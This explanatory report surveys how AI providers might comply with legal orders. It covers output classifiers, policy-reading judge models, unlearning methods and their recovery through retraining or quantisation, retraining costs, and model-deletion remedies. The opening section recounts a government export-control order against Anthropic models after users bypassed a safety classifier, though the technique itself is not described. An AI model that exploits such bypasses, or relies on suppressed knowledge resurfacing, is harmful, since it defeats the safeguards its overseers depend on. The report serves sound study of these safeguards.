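The written export-control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Perez notes that the government did not publish the directive or state its legal basis.

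Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening. Checking nationality at login would not have solved the problem. Greenberg Traurig points out that a customer's software can send requests on behalf of foreign employees whom Anthropic never sees.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though the announcement includes no figure for the increase. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong.

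The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports.

### Whether the order was justified

Officials argued that Anthropic had taken the risk too lightly. In *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), one official said the company knew users might bypass the safeguards and released the model anyway. Another source familiar with the government's thinking said the government would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Officials also considered Mythos more dangerous than competing models, so a bypass that would be tolerable in another model might matter more in Mythos.

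Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and revealed nothing special about Mythos. When it repeated the exploit demonstration with eight other models, all succeeded, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the same standard would stop almost all new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

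*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. They wrote that defenders needed the model and that others could find flaws in the same way. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive, according to CyberScoop.

Anthropic has the stronger case about this technique on the available evidence, but that evidence comes largely from Anthropic, and Moussouris reviewed Amazon's report at the company's request. If CAISI really thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, the order is even harder to defend on technical grounds. The officials' broader concern that another bypass might release much more of Mythos's ability is reasonable, but the government published no evidence that anyone had found one.

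Moussouris had also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. The new classifier stopped the reported technique, but it also caused more false alarms in coding, which supports the second prediction.

Anthropic later relaxed the rule to let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, though the model still may not develop ways to exploit them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in the company's coding tool, partly because of this change. A company under a court order cannot reduce its false alarms that way, because only the court can relax the rule.

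### What a classifier cannot see

A classifier evaluates the text or picture it receives, which may not contain the fact that decides the legal question. For example, "Fix this code" reads the same whether a defender or an attacker types it.

The Amsterdam order depends on consent and residence, which a classifier cannot determine from a picture alone. More training would not help, since two equally revealing pictures can differ in legality because of facts that neither picture shows.

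A classifier cannot determine from a sentence alone whether a factual claim is false. If the organisation Campact accepted a public grant next year, the claim that taxes help fund it would become true, but a classifier trained on this year's examples would still block the claim. The task is easier when a court order specifies the claim, because the classifier only has to recognise that claim. However, it would miss a new false claim about the same organisation.

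Reports about a lawsuit pose another difficulty because they usually have to repeat the accusation. A well-trained classifier can often recognise that "A court barred xAI from spreading the claim that taxes fund Campact" is ordinary news, but it cannot predict whether the user will publish the whole sentence or only the accusation. If replies are streamed, the classifier may also stop one that begins "Taxes help to fund Campact, according to a post that a Hamburg court has banned" before the words after the comma appear.

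### Classifiers that read the rule each time

A company may have only days to comply with an order, and training a classifier can take longer. The company can instead give a general language model the text of the rule and use it to judge each reply. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind. The operator loads the policy documents, and software finds the passages most relevant to the reply. One model then generates arguments that the reply breaks the rules, and another generates arguments in its defense, usually for two rounds. A third model scores the reply from 1 to 3 for the breach of the rules and from 1 to 3 for the practical danger. A total of 5 or 6 means unsafe, 4 means borderline, and anything lower means safe.

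This scoring works better for dangerous content than for court orders. A reply that prints a banned lyric might score 3 for the breach but only 1 for practical danger, which makes it borderline. To enforce a court order, an operator would have to remove the danger score.

CourtGuard averaged 87% accuracy on eight sets of safety tests without any training of its own. Among trained classifiers, the widely used Llama Guard 4 averaged 77% and WildGuard averaged 86%. CourtGuard's main advantage is that it can apply a different policy. When the researchers replaced its safety policy with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism, it judged 90 of 100 edits correctly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which also reads a written policy, matched that score, and the ordinary model it is based on got 86 right.

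A legal expert also reviewed CourtGuard's reasoning and verdicts in 33 difficult cases under European privacy and copyright law, and agreed with it in 31 of them (93.9%). The expert did not decide the cases independently, which probably made agreement more likely.

These accuracy rates are too low for screening all the traffic of a large service. If CourtGuard wrongly flagged 10% of lawful requests, it would block about a million of the 10 million in the earlier example. It is also slow because each verdict takes several rounds of writing. It would be more useful for reviewing the small share of replies that a faster classifier has flagged.

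A model that is given a rule may not rely on it. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking content that broke a written policy and deleting only the rule it violated, so that the correct verdict became "safe". The small model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was built to apply written policies, changed its verdict in only 36%. A classifier that doesn't rely on the written rule might keep blocking a claim after a court has lifted the order against it. It might also miss a banned sentence that looks harmless, such as one about an organisation's funding.

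An operator can check for this by testing the same content with and without the rule. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does something similar for images. It pairs one image with two policies that require opposite verdicts, and counts the classifier as correct only if both verdicts are right.

A service with hundreds of orders also needs to find the right rule quickly. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) arranges policies in a tree that an operator can edit, and a classifier selects the relevant branch before judging the content. A separate check for approving an agent's actions took an average of 1.33 seconds per task, compared with 4.80 seconds for a language model trained as a judge. Neither let through a policy violation in the paper's tests.

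## Unlearning by editing the weights

A classifier can keep a song lyric from reaching the user, but the model can still write it. Unlearning changes the model itself. The developer chooses a forget set, such as the nine authors' lyrics in the Munich case, and a retain set, which is all or a sample of the remaining training data. The goal is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set.

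Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write this goal as

p_u = arg min D(p, p*)

Here p* describes the outputs of a model retrained without the forget set, D measures how far a model's outputs p are from that ideal, and p_u is the closest match a method can reach. Developers of large models rarely have p*, because they use unlearning to avoid the cost of retraining. They have to train towards a substitute goal and hope the result comes close to p*.

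Unlearning suits memorised text much better than false claims, which often have no source text to put in the forget set. A model can still answer questions about a text it has never seen, by guessing. If it has unlearned a song, it may write new words under the old title, which would usually satisfy an order against the lyrics. But it may also invent an answer when asked who funds Campact, and unlearning Campact's own website would probably make a false answer more likely.

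### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training changes the weights to make each training text more probable. Gradient ascent does the reverse for the forget set. It minimises

L_GA = average of log π(y | x) over the forget set

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model continues the prompt x with the text y.

This quantity has no lower limit. Cutting a lyric's probability from 50% to 5% lowers the quantity by 2.3, and so does cutting the probability from one in a billion to one in ten billion, although no user would notice the second change. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the lyric has effectively gone, and the model uses those same weights for everything else it does.

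Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. In their tests, general ability soon dropped to zero and the model wrote gibberish. Xu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *OBLIVIATE*, saw the same when they tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels. The original model correctly answered 37.6% of four-option questions about the novels and 46.4% of the questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test. After gradient ascent, it scored 26.4% and 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

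Developers usually try to limit the damage with a second term:

L = L_forget + λ L_retain

The retain term rewards the model for still predicting the retain set well, or for staying close to the original model's predictions on it. The number λ sets how much this term counts. The retain term helps, but the two terms can require opposite changes to the same weight.

### Negative preference optimisation

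Negative preference optimisation (NPO) reduces the pressure as the model forgets. Let r be the probability that the current model gives a text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises

L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β) over the forget set

At the start r = 1. As r approaches zero, so does the loss, and little remains to be gained from lowering the probability further. Compared with gradient ascent, the strength of each push is

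2r^β / (1 + r^β)

If β = 1, the weight on NPO's gradient is 1 at the start and about 0.02 once the text has become a hundred times less likely. A smaller β makes NPO behave more like gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that NPO approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does.

In the Harry Potter experiment, NPO kept the model's general knowledge score at 44.9%, but the model still answered 30.7% of the questions about the novels and had forgotten less than the model that collapsed. SimNPO, a later variant, drops the comparison with the original model.

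### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the model's internal state, the long list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. It minimises

L_RMU = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set

Here h(x) is the internal state that the text x produces at a chosen layer, h₀(x) is the state it produced in the original model, u is a random direction, c sets how far the state should move in that direction, and α sets the weight of the retain set. When the model processes forbidden material, its internal state is scrambled so that later layers can't use it. On other material, the state should not change. Both terms have a minimum of zero, so training has a natural stopping point.

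*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the method as a way to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks. Its first version steered the model's internal state towards that of a "novice" instead of in a random direction, and changed only three layers. The open model Zephyr-7B's score on hazardous biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its general-knowledge score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Guessing on the biology questions would score 25%.

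### Testing on invented authors and real books

Two tests dominate research on forgetting particular texts. One is *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. The tester trains a model on all 4,000 answers, then uses an unlearning method to try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can know about them only from this training, and the tester can train a comparison model that never saw the forgotten ones with little compute.

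None of the unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues tried in January 2024 worked well. Later that year, negative preference optimization (NPO) became the first method to give reasonable results when forgetting half of the data, whereas earlier methods had struggled to forget a tenth.

*MUSE* (2024) uses real text. Its news part divides BBC articles into a forget set and a retain set. Its books part uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and pages from a fan encyclopedia as the retain set. The test measures word-for-word recall separately from knowledge of the content, which it checks with questions GPT-4 wrote about the text. Word-for-word recall is the more relevant measure for most copyright orders. MUSE also measures whether an attacker can tell that a text was in the training data, how well the model still performs on the retain set, and how well a method works on larger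 forget sets and repeated requests.

*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, November 2026) reports results for eleven methods on both tests. The table shows five of the methods. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better in every column. The TOFU figures are for forgetting 10% of the authors.

| Method | TOFU: forgetting | TOFU: retention | News: forgetting | News: retention | Books: forgetting | Books: retention |
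|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| NPO | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| SimNPO | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| RMU | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of all eleven | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.42 |

RMU was almost perfect on the invented authors. On Harry Potter, it removed the model's knowledge of the novels, but also everything the test checked from the fan encyclopedia, which is hard to keep because it describes the same characters and places. A company ordered to remove a novel would have the same problem with reviews, study guides and interviews with the author.

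No method scored above 0.61 on both forgetting and retention in either part of MUSE. *EvoMU* (2026) similarly found that several methods removed the novels in the books part but severely damaged what the model should have kept.

Even these scores may overstate how well unlearning would work under a court order. TOFU and MUSE add the forget set to a finished model through a short round of extra training. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) contrasts this with the hazardous knowledge in the WMDP test, which models pick up during general training. A famous lyric is more like the hazardous knowledge, because it may have appeared on hundreds of websites in the general training data. The tested models are also far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

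A very high forgetting score can be a fault. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU with a model retrained without the forget set. The retrained model scored 0.31 for forgetting, because it still guessed some answers or gave them a fair probability. Gradient ascent with a retain set scored 0.97. Forgetting so much more than a retrained model can reveal which material the developer removed, and so expose a person who had asked for deletion to protect their privacy. SimNPO ranked first overall because it stayed closest to the retrained model, but the ranking changed when the researchers combined the scores differently.

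### Forgotten material that returns

All these scores depend on how the model answers direct questions. *K-Bench* (2026) argues that a model can score well on TOFU by refusing to answer, even if the information can still be recovered by other means. Rewording the question may be enough to recover it. Dorna and colleagues cite an experiment in which paraphrased questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold.

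Further training can also bring the material back. This matters because companies keep training deployed models to update them, and many let customers train their own versions. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget ten of TOFU's authors and then trained it briefly on harmless text. Training on facts about the forgotten authors restored relatively little. Training on questions about other authors restored much more if their wording resembled that of the forgotten questions. For example, after practice on the full name of an author born in Taipei, a model could again give the full name of a forgotten author born in Kuwait City. The new text didn't contain that name, so it must have still been in the model's weights.

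The topic of the new training text mattered less than earlier research had suggested. When Yoon and colleagues repeated an older Harry Potter experiment with equal amounts of training on each text, meaningless filler restored about as much of the unlearned material as passages about Harry Potter did.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) examined models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. After a modest amount of further training, accuracy on the forgotten material rose by 27 percentage points for RMU and 30 for an adaptive version. Some other models recovered little, but mainly because unlearning had already ruined their general behaviour, so their low recovery doesn't show that unlearning worked.

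If the further training includes the forgotten material, recovery is weak evidence that the model had retained it, since any model can learn a lyric from a copy. A better test is whether the unlearned model learns the material faster than a model that never saw it. Dorna and colleagues found that many unlearned models did, which suggests that they had retained part of it.

### Compressed weights

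Operators often make a model cheaper to run by storing its weights with fewer digits, which is called quantisation. *QUAIL* (2026) explains how this can undo unlearning. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.8. Storing each in four bits leaves 16 possible values, so each value covers a range 0.1 wide. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.23 to 0.26, both numbers fall between 0.2 and 0.3 and become the same stored value. The quantised model then has the weight it would have had without unlearning. With eight bits, each range is only about 0.006 wide, so the two numbers become different stored values and the model keeps the change.

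This creates an awkward choice. Small changes to the weights do less harm to other abilities, but compression is more likely to erase them.

The problem doesn't affect every unlearned model. Dorna and colleagues tested about 400 and found no general rise in correct answers, as measured by word overlap, after four-bit compression. Measures based on the probability of the correct answer were less stable. An operator should therefore test the compressed version it will deploy, since a good result for the uncompressed model may not carry over.

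### What probes find inside the model

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (January 2026) looked for traces of the forget set without relying on the model's replies. They trained two simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal state whether a text belonged to the forget set. One probe used the original model and the other used the unlearned model. The researchers then estimated how much information about the answer the two models still shared. They call this residual knowledge and measure it in bits, with a maximum of one bit because there are only two possible answers.

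The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU were:

| | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent with a retain set | NPO | SimNPO | RMU | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality, judged from outputs | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Residual knowledge, in bits | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.002 |

SimNPO and RMU look equally good when judged by the model's outputs, but SimNPO left almost twice as much residual knowledge as RMU. Even RMU left about 40 times as much as retraining did. These estimates are lower bounds, so the true amounts may be higher.

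The probes show that a model's internal state reacts differently to a text it was supposed to forget, but this residual knowledge is not the same as a stored copy. A person can likewise recognise a song without being able to recite it. The measure is still a useful warning because, across three families of models, it had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.71 with how often further training brought material back.

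RMU's low figure is hard to reconcile with its large recovery in the TRIAGE tests, but both results can be right because the two studies used different material and measures. Together they suggest that a low reading on one probe is weak evidence that the knowledge has been permanently removed.

### Removing data, removing knowledge and suppressing output

Bogen and colleagues warn that treating removal and suppression as interchangeable causes confusion about what unlearning can achieve. Removal applies to particular documents, which a developer can leave out when retraining. Some other methods have the same effect, but only if the developer builds them into training from the start.

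Removing documents cannot target knowledge that the model has pieced together from many of them, such as what Spiderman looks like, because no list of documents contains exactly that knowledge. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would remove far too much. Deleting only the official pictures would leave pictures of fans in costume, which also show what he looks like.

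By this account, most unlearning methods for generative models are forms of suppression, because the developer has already trained the model on the material and the methods don't guarantee that the material's effect is gone. Bogen and colleagues consider these methods closer to refusal training than to deletion.

Ren and colleagues classify the methods by their designers' intent. Gradient ascent and NPO are meant to remove knowledge, while RMU is meant only to suppress it. But Ren and colleagues also describe growing evidence that the methods meant for removal work much like suppression, and in the January 2026 audit RMU left the least knowledge behind. A company's description of its method as "removal" is therefore not reliable evidence of what the weights still contain.

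Traces left in the weights may not matter when an order prohibits only an output. The Hamburg injunction concerns what Grok tells people about Campact, and the Amsterdam order concerns the pictures it makes. If unlearning brings the violation rate low enough, the remaining traces do not themselves breach such an order. But further training might revive the output, so the company should repeat its tests after each update.

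Complete removal wouldn't guarantee compliance with such an order either, because a model can infer the removed information from details in a user's message and general patterns it has learned. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model that no longer contains a person's medical data but infers their illness from their address, their age and what it has learned about similar people.

An order against storage is different because the Munich court considers memorised lyrics in the weights an unlawful copy even if nobody ever sees them. An unlearned model that can recite a song again after training on unrelated text probably still contains that copy in the court's sense. GEMA would find this harder to prove, because the court inferred memorisation from ChatGPT's answers to simple prompts, and unlearning would have changed those answers. But OpenAI would have to defend the claim that the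 copy was gone, and the research gives that claim little support.

The method that Tiwary and colleagues propose might comply with an order against an output, but it could hardly comply with an order against storage, because it keeps the original model and uses it to write every reply. The original model writes a draft, and the system compares the probabilities that the original and unlearned models assign to it. If the original's is much higher, the draft probably contains forgotten material, so the system rejects it and tries again. On TOFU this raised average retention from 0.63 to 0.96 and slightly improved forgetting. On MUSE's news articles it improved forgetting from 0.58 to 0.89, but retention fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

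### The case for stronger methods

Researchers who build unlearning methods reply that the failures mostly concern older techniques, and that each has a cause they can address. Their best results on direct questions are strong. In *BLADE* (2026), a small model unlearned 1% of TOFU's authors, and Claude Opus 4.7 then graded its replies from 0 to 2 for how much forgotten information they gave away. NPO averaged 1.23 and the new method 0.01, and both preserved the retained answers equally well. In the Harry Potter experiment by Xu and colleagues, their own method cut accuracy on the novels to 25.8%, about the level of guessing. General knowledge fell by less than one percentage point, and the model wrote as fluently as before.

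Researchers have also made progress on preventing models from recovering unlearned material through further training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that recovery happens because existing methods mainly change the strongest patterns in the model's internal state, which later training easily restores. A method that targets weaker patterns resisted recovery significantly better and kept unrelated abilities. Yoon and colleagues propose a simpler remedy of rewriting the forget set in many different sentence structures before unlearning it. This reduced recovery, sped up forgetting and did less damage to the rest of the model.

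*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its method kept memorisation low on both parts of MUSE after the weights were compressed to four bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that perturbing only about 0.1% of the weights during training made unlearning much more resistant to compression. These results weaken the argument that unlearning must either damage the model or disappear when an operator compresses it.

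However, success on one test does not carry over to the others. Some of the unlearning in BLADE's near-perfect model was undone when the researchers trained it again on the forget set. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method whose models relearn the material more slowly than those treated with gradient ascent or NPO, but still faster than a retrained model. The newer methods make unlearning a more credible way to suppress an output, but the results don't yet show that the material has left the weights.

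### One order after another

A large provider will receive orders at different times. It might have to make its model forget nine authors' songs in November, a novel in January and a private person's address in March. Unlearning is less suited to a series of orders than filtering, which only requires adding entries to a list for each new order.

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why repeated unlearning damages a model. Each round reduces general ability, and the losses add up. Rounds for similar requests also interfere with each other. After forgetting one songwriter's lyrics, a model may have partly forgotten another's. If so, unlearning the second songwriter's lyrics at full strength overshoots and does extra damage. In an experiment with five consecutive requests on TOFU, each round reduced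 ability more than the same request would have on a fresh copy of the model.

In other studies, the damage can grow quickly. *FIT to Forget* (2026) found that a Llama 3 model declined rapidly after only 25 requests handled with gradient ascent. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used SimNPO to handle four consecutive requests drawn from MUSE's news articles. Between the first and the fourth, the model lost 37.1% of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. Adding a term to the training objective reduced this decline to 3.0%, but forgetting weakened with each request, falling from 0.84 to 0.60 on the paper's scale.

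Even the smaller loss could become serious. A drop of 3.0% over three further requests is about 1% per request, and at that rate the model would have only about a third of the retained knowledge left after another hundred requests. A worldwide service could plausibly receive that many orders, though nobody has shown that the rate of decline would stay constant.

Newer methods take account of earlier rounds of unlearning. Wuerkaixi and colleagues unlearn material less strongly if earlier rounds have already weakened it, and steer different requests towards different weights. Their method kept over 95% of the model's general usefulness, while some alternatives lost all of it. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) addresses the risk that a later round will revive what an earlier one suppressed. The developer may no longer have the earlier forget set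 to check for this, particularly if it was required to delete the data. The method therefore restricts each new change to directions that should leave earlier results intact, and it outperformed other methods for repeated requests.

A developer could avoid the accumulation by keeping the original weights and, for each new order, unlearning all the material together from that starting point. The developer could also restore material after a court lifts an order. But the unlearning job would grow with each order, and the developer would have to keep every forget set. The developer would also have to keep the original model, which still contains everything the courts have ordered removed, and an order against storage may forbid that.

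## Retraining, deletion and released copies

A developer that retrains a model can delete the original once the new one is ready. If the developer has found and removed every copy of a lyric from the training data, the new weights cannot contain it, so later training on unrelated text cannot bring it back.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the material, even with 300 million tokens of training on it, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use the information when it appeared in their input, as it would after a web search.

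### What retraining leaves behind

Finding every copy of a well-known song's lyrics is difficult. They appear on lyrics sites, in subtitles and in forum posts, often with small mistakes, and reviews may each quote a different part. A search for exact matches misses the altered copies, just as an exact filter does. Deleting everything a broader search finds also removes reviews and interviews, which leaves the new model less able to answer questions about the song.

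Developers also train new models on text that earlier models wrote. If that text includes the lyrics, the new model can learn them from it.

Retraining helps even less against a false claim, because the new model can still invent it. The new model can also retrieve a song through web search. A company that retrains its model to comply with an order against an output will therefore probably still need a filter or classifier.

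### The cost of a training run

Developers rarely publish what their largest training runs cost. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, equivalent to 16,000 chips running continuously for about 80 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $62 million. DeepSeek estimated that training its V3 model, also from 2024, cost $5.6 million at the same hourly price, excluding earlier experiments.

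Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, it would pass $1 billion by 2027, though more efficient training may have slowed the increase since the paper was published. A developer that retrains a model must also repeat the later stages of training, which teach the model to follow instructions and refuse requests, and test the result for safety.

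The time retraining takes is as much of an obstacle as its cost. If xAI responded to the Amsterdam order only by retraining Grok for 80 days, and Grok violated the order every day, xAI would owe €8 million in penalties before the new model was ready. A provider that received one order a month would receive two or three more in that time.

Retraining is much cheaper when the developer was going to train a new model anyway. The developer can add the songs named in recent orders to an exclusion list and apply it before the next planned run. Until then, it has to rely on faster measures.

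### Training a model in pieces

A developer can make removal cheaper by planning for it before training. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed one such design, called SISA, in *Machine Unlearning*. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated, and it works as follows:

1. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, called shards.
2. It trains one model on each shard, adding the data in slices and saving the weights before each new slice.
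3. It combines the models' answers, for example by a vote.
4. To remove an item, it finds the model that saw it, goes back to the weights saved before that slice, and retrains only that model from there.

With SISA, removing data was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for a set of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast for pictures of house numbers. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it was only 1.36 times as fast, with some loss of accuracy. Each model learns from only one shard of the data, so using more shards usually makes the models weaker. A chatbot built from 20 such models would also need about 20 times as much computing for each token as a single model of the same size.

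Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest a simpler method for a single model. The developer saves the weights often during training. If a source turns out to be unauthorised, the developer goes back to the last version saved before the model was trained on that source and repeats the rest of the training without it.

Both methods work best when the material appears only once. If k copies of a lyric are scattered at random over S shards, the expected number of shards that contain at least one is

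S × [1 − (1 − 1/S)^k]

If a single model reads its training data once in random order, and the material to be removed appears k times, the developer must restart training from before the first copy. On average, this means repeating k/(k + 1) of the training.

| Copies of the lyric | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share of a single run to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 13 | 95% |
| 200 | 20 | 99.5% |

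For a famous song, either method would take almost as much computation as retraining from scratch. The developer could avoid this by putting all copies of a song in one shard or at the end of training, but it would have to guess in advance which songs might lead to a court order.

FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI and its partners released in 2025, lets an operator remove data without retraining. It is a mixture of experts, a model with several groups of weights, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. Developers normally train all the experts together, but in FlexOlmo each data owner trains a separate expert on its own data, alongside a fixed copy of a shared public model so that the experts will fit together. An operator can then remove an owner's data by leaving out that owner's expert.

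The FlexOlmo team tested models with up to 37 billion weights on 31 tasks. Adding the data owners' experts to the public model improved its performance by 41% on average. The combined model also outperformed an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same amount of computing, so training in modules did not seem to reduce performance.

When an operator removes a module, the model loses everything it learned from that owner's data. This suits a newspaper that withdraws its whole archive. But an order about one song would require the operator to remove a music publisher's entire module or retrain it without the song. Either way, the shared model would keep whatever it learned from copies of the song in the public data.

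### Deletion orders against Everalbum and Rite Aid

A regulator can order a company to delete a whole model, which avoids the problem of removing data from it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, did this to Everalbum, whose app Ever stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that the company had turned on face recognition by default for most users and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The FTC announced the final settlement on 7 May 2021, according to Orrick's *FTC settles with photo app developer over its facial recognition technology* (2021).

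The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* set these deadlines:

| Time allowed | What Everalbum had to delete |
|---|---|
| 30 days | Photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts |
| 90 days | Face embeddings, which are numbers describing a face, of users who had not expressly agreed to them |
| 90 days | All models and algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users |

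Everalbum had to give the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, for each deletion. It could keep material that it had another legal duty to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit, but had to describe what it kept and why. The FTC could demand further sworn reports within ten days, interview staff and send investigators posing as customers. The order did not require an outside expert to confirm that the models were gone.

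Because of the words "in whole or in part", Everalbum could not avoid deleting a model by arguing that the photos had only a small influence on it, or by offering unlearning instead. The words also seem to cover any later model the company might have built from the old one.

Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the deletion of models an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest. He contrasted it with earlier cases in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but both companies kept the algorithms they had developed with improperly obtained data.

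The FTC accused Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, of using face recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid settles FTC allegations regarding use of facial recognition technology* reports that the agency's 2024 order likewise required the chain to delete the photos and videos, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them, and banned it from using such systems for five years. Rite Aid's chief executive also had to certify compliance every year, according to the FTC.

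These systems had a narrow purpose, and the disputed photos were central to it. Deleting a general chatbot because it memorised nine songs would also remove its ability to translate, write code and answer medical questions. A court would have a better reason to order deletion if much of the training data had been obtained unlawfully, or if the company had ignored milder orders.

### Whether a later fix can cure unlawful copying

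Utsunomiya and colleagues think that developers rely too much on fixing models after training. They argue that a developer who trained on copyrighted work without permission would remain liable even if unlearning or a filter worked perfectly, making the outputs the same as those of a model retrained without that work.

Their main reason is that the infringement is complete as soon as the developer copies the work. Deleting the copy later is like returning stolen property, which may reduce the punishment but does not undo the theft. They also argue that the weights can themselves be a copy. American law defines a copy as a work fixed in a stable form from which people can perceive it, directly or with the help of a machine. Weights are a stable file, and a filter that hides a memorised song does not stop someone with access to the weights from extracting it.

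A website's terms may forbid automated copying even where copyright law would allow it. Unlawful copying may also save a developer licence fees and get it to market earlier. Utsunomiya and colleagues warn that if a developer only has to delete its source files when caught, breaking the law may be the cheaper choice. They cite Everalbum as an example of a remedy that takes away this gain.

The argument is persuasive about compensation for past copying, but it is less useful to a court deciding what the company must do next. If a completed infringement cannot be undone, retraining and deletion cannot undo it. The claim about weights also applies better to filters than to perfect unlearning, because nobody can extract a song by querying a model whose outputs exactly match those of a model that never saw the song.

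Courts also disagree about whether training is unlawful. Utsunomiya and colleagues rely on *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a federal judge in California refused in 2025 to excuse Anthropic's collection of pirated books. But the same ruling held that training on books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law. They also rely on *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, about a company that copied legal summaries to build a competing research tool. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court has since upheld the finding that this was not fair use. That decision strengthens their case against products that compete with their sources, but a general chatbot is less similar to the tool in that case.

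Courts have good reason to count suppression as compliance when an order concerns outputs. Suppression stops the harm that the order addresses, much sooner than retraining would. Companies would also have less reason to pay for good filters if courts gave no credit for them. In the English case *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. Getty could still pursue its other claims, and a court can likewise accept a filter as compliance while making the company pay for earlier copying.

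### Munich and London on whether weights are a copy

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich court treated the memorised lyrics as an unlawful copy even though the model stores them only as probability values (The Decoder, *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*).

In 2026, the same court reached a similar result in GEMA's case against Suno, whose AI generates music. The court compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which loses some detail but is still a copy (The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026)).

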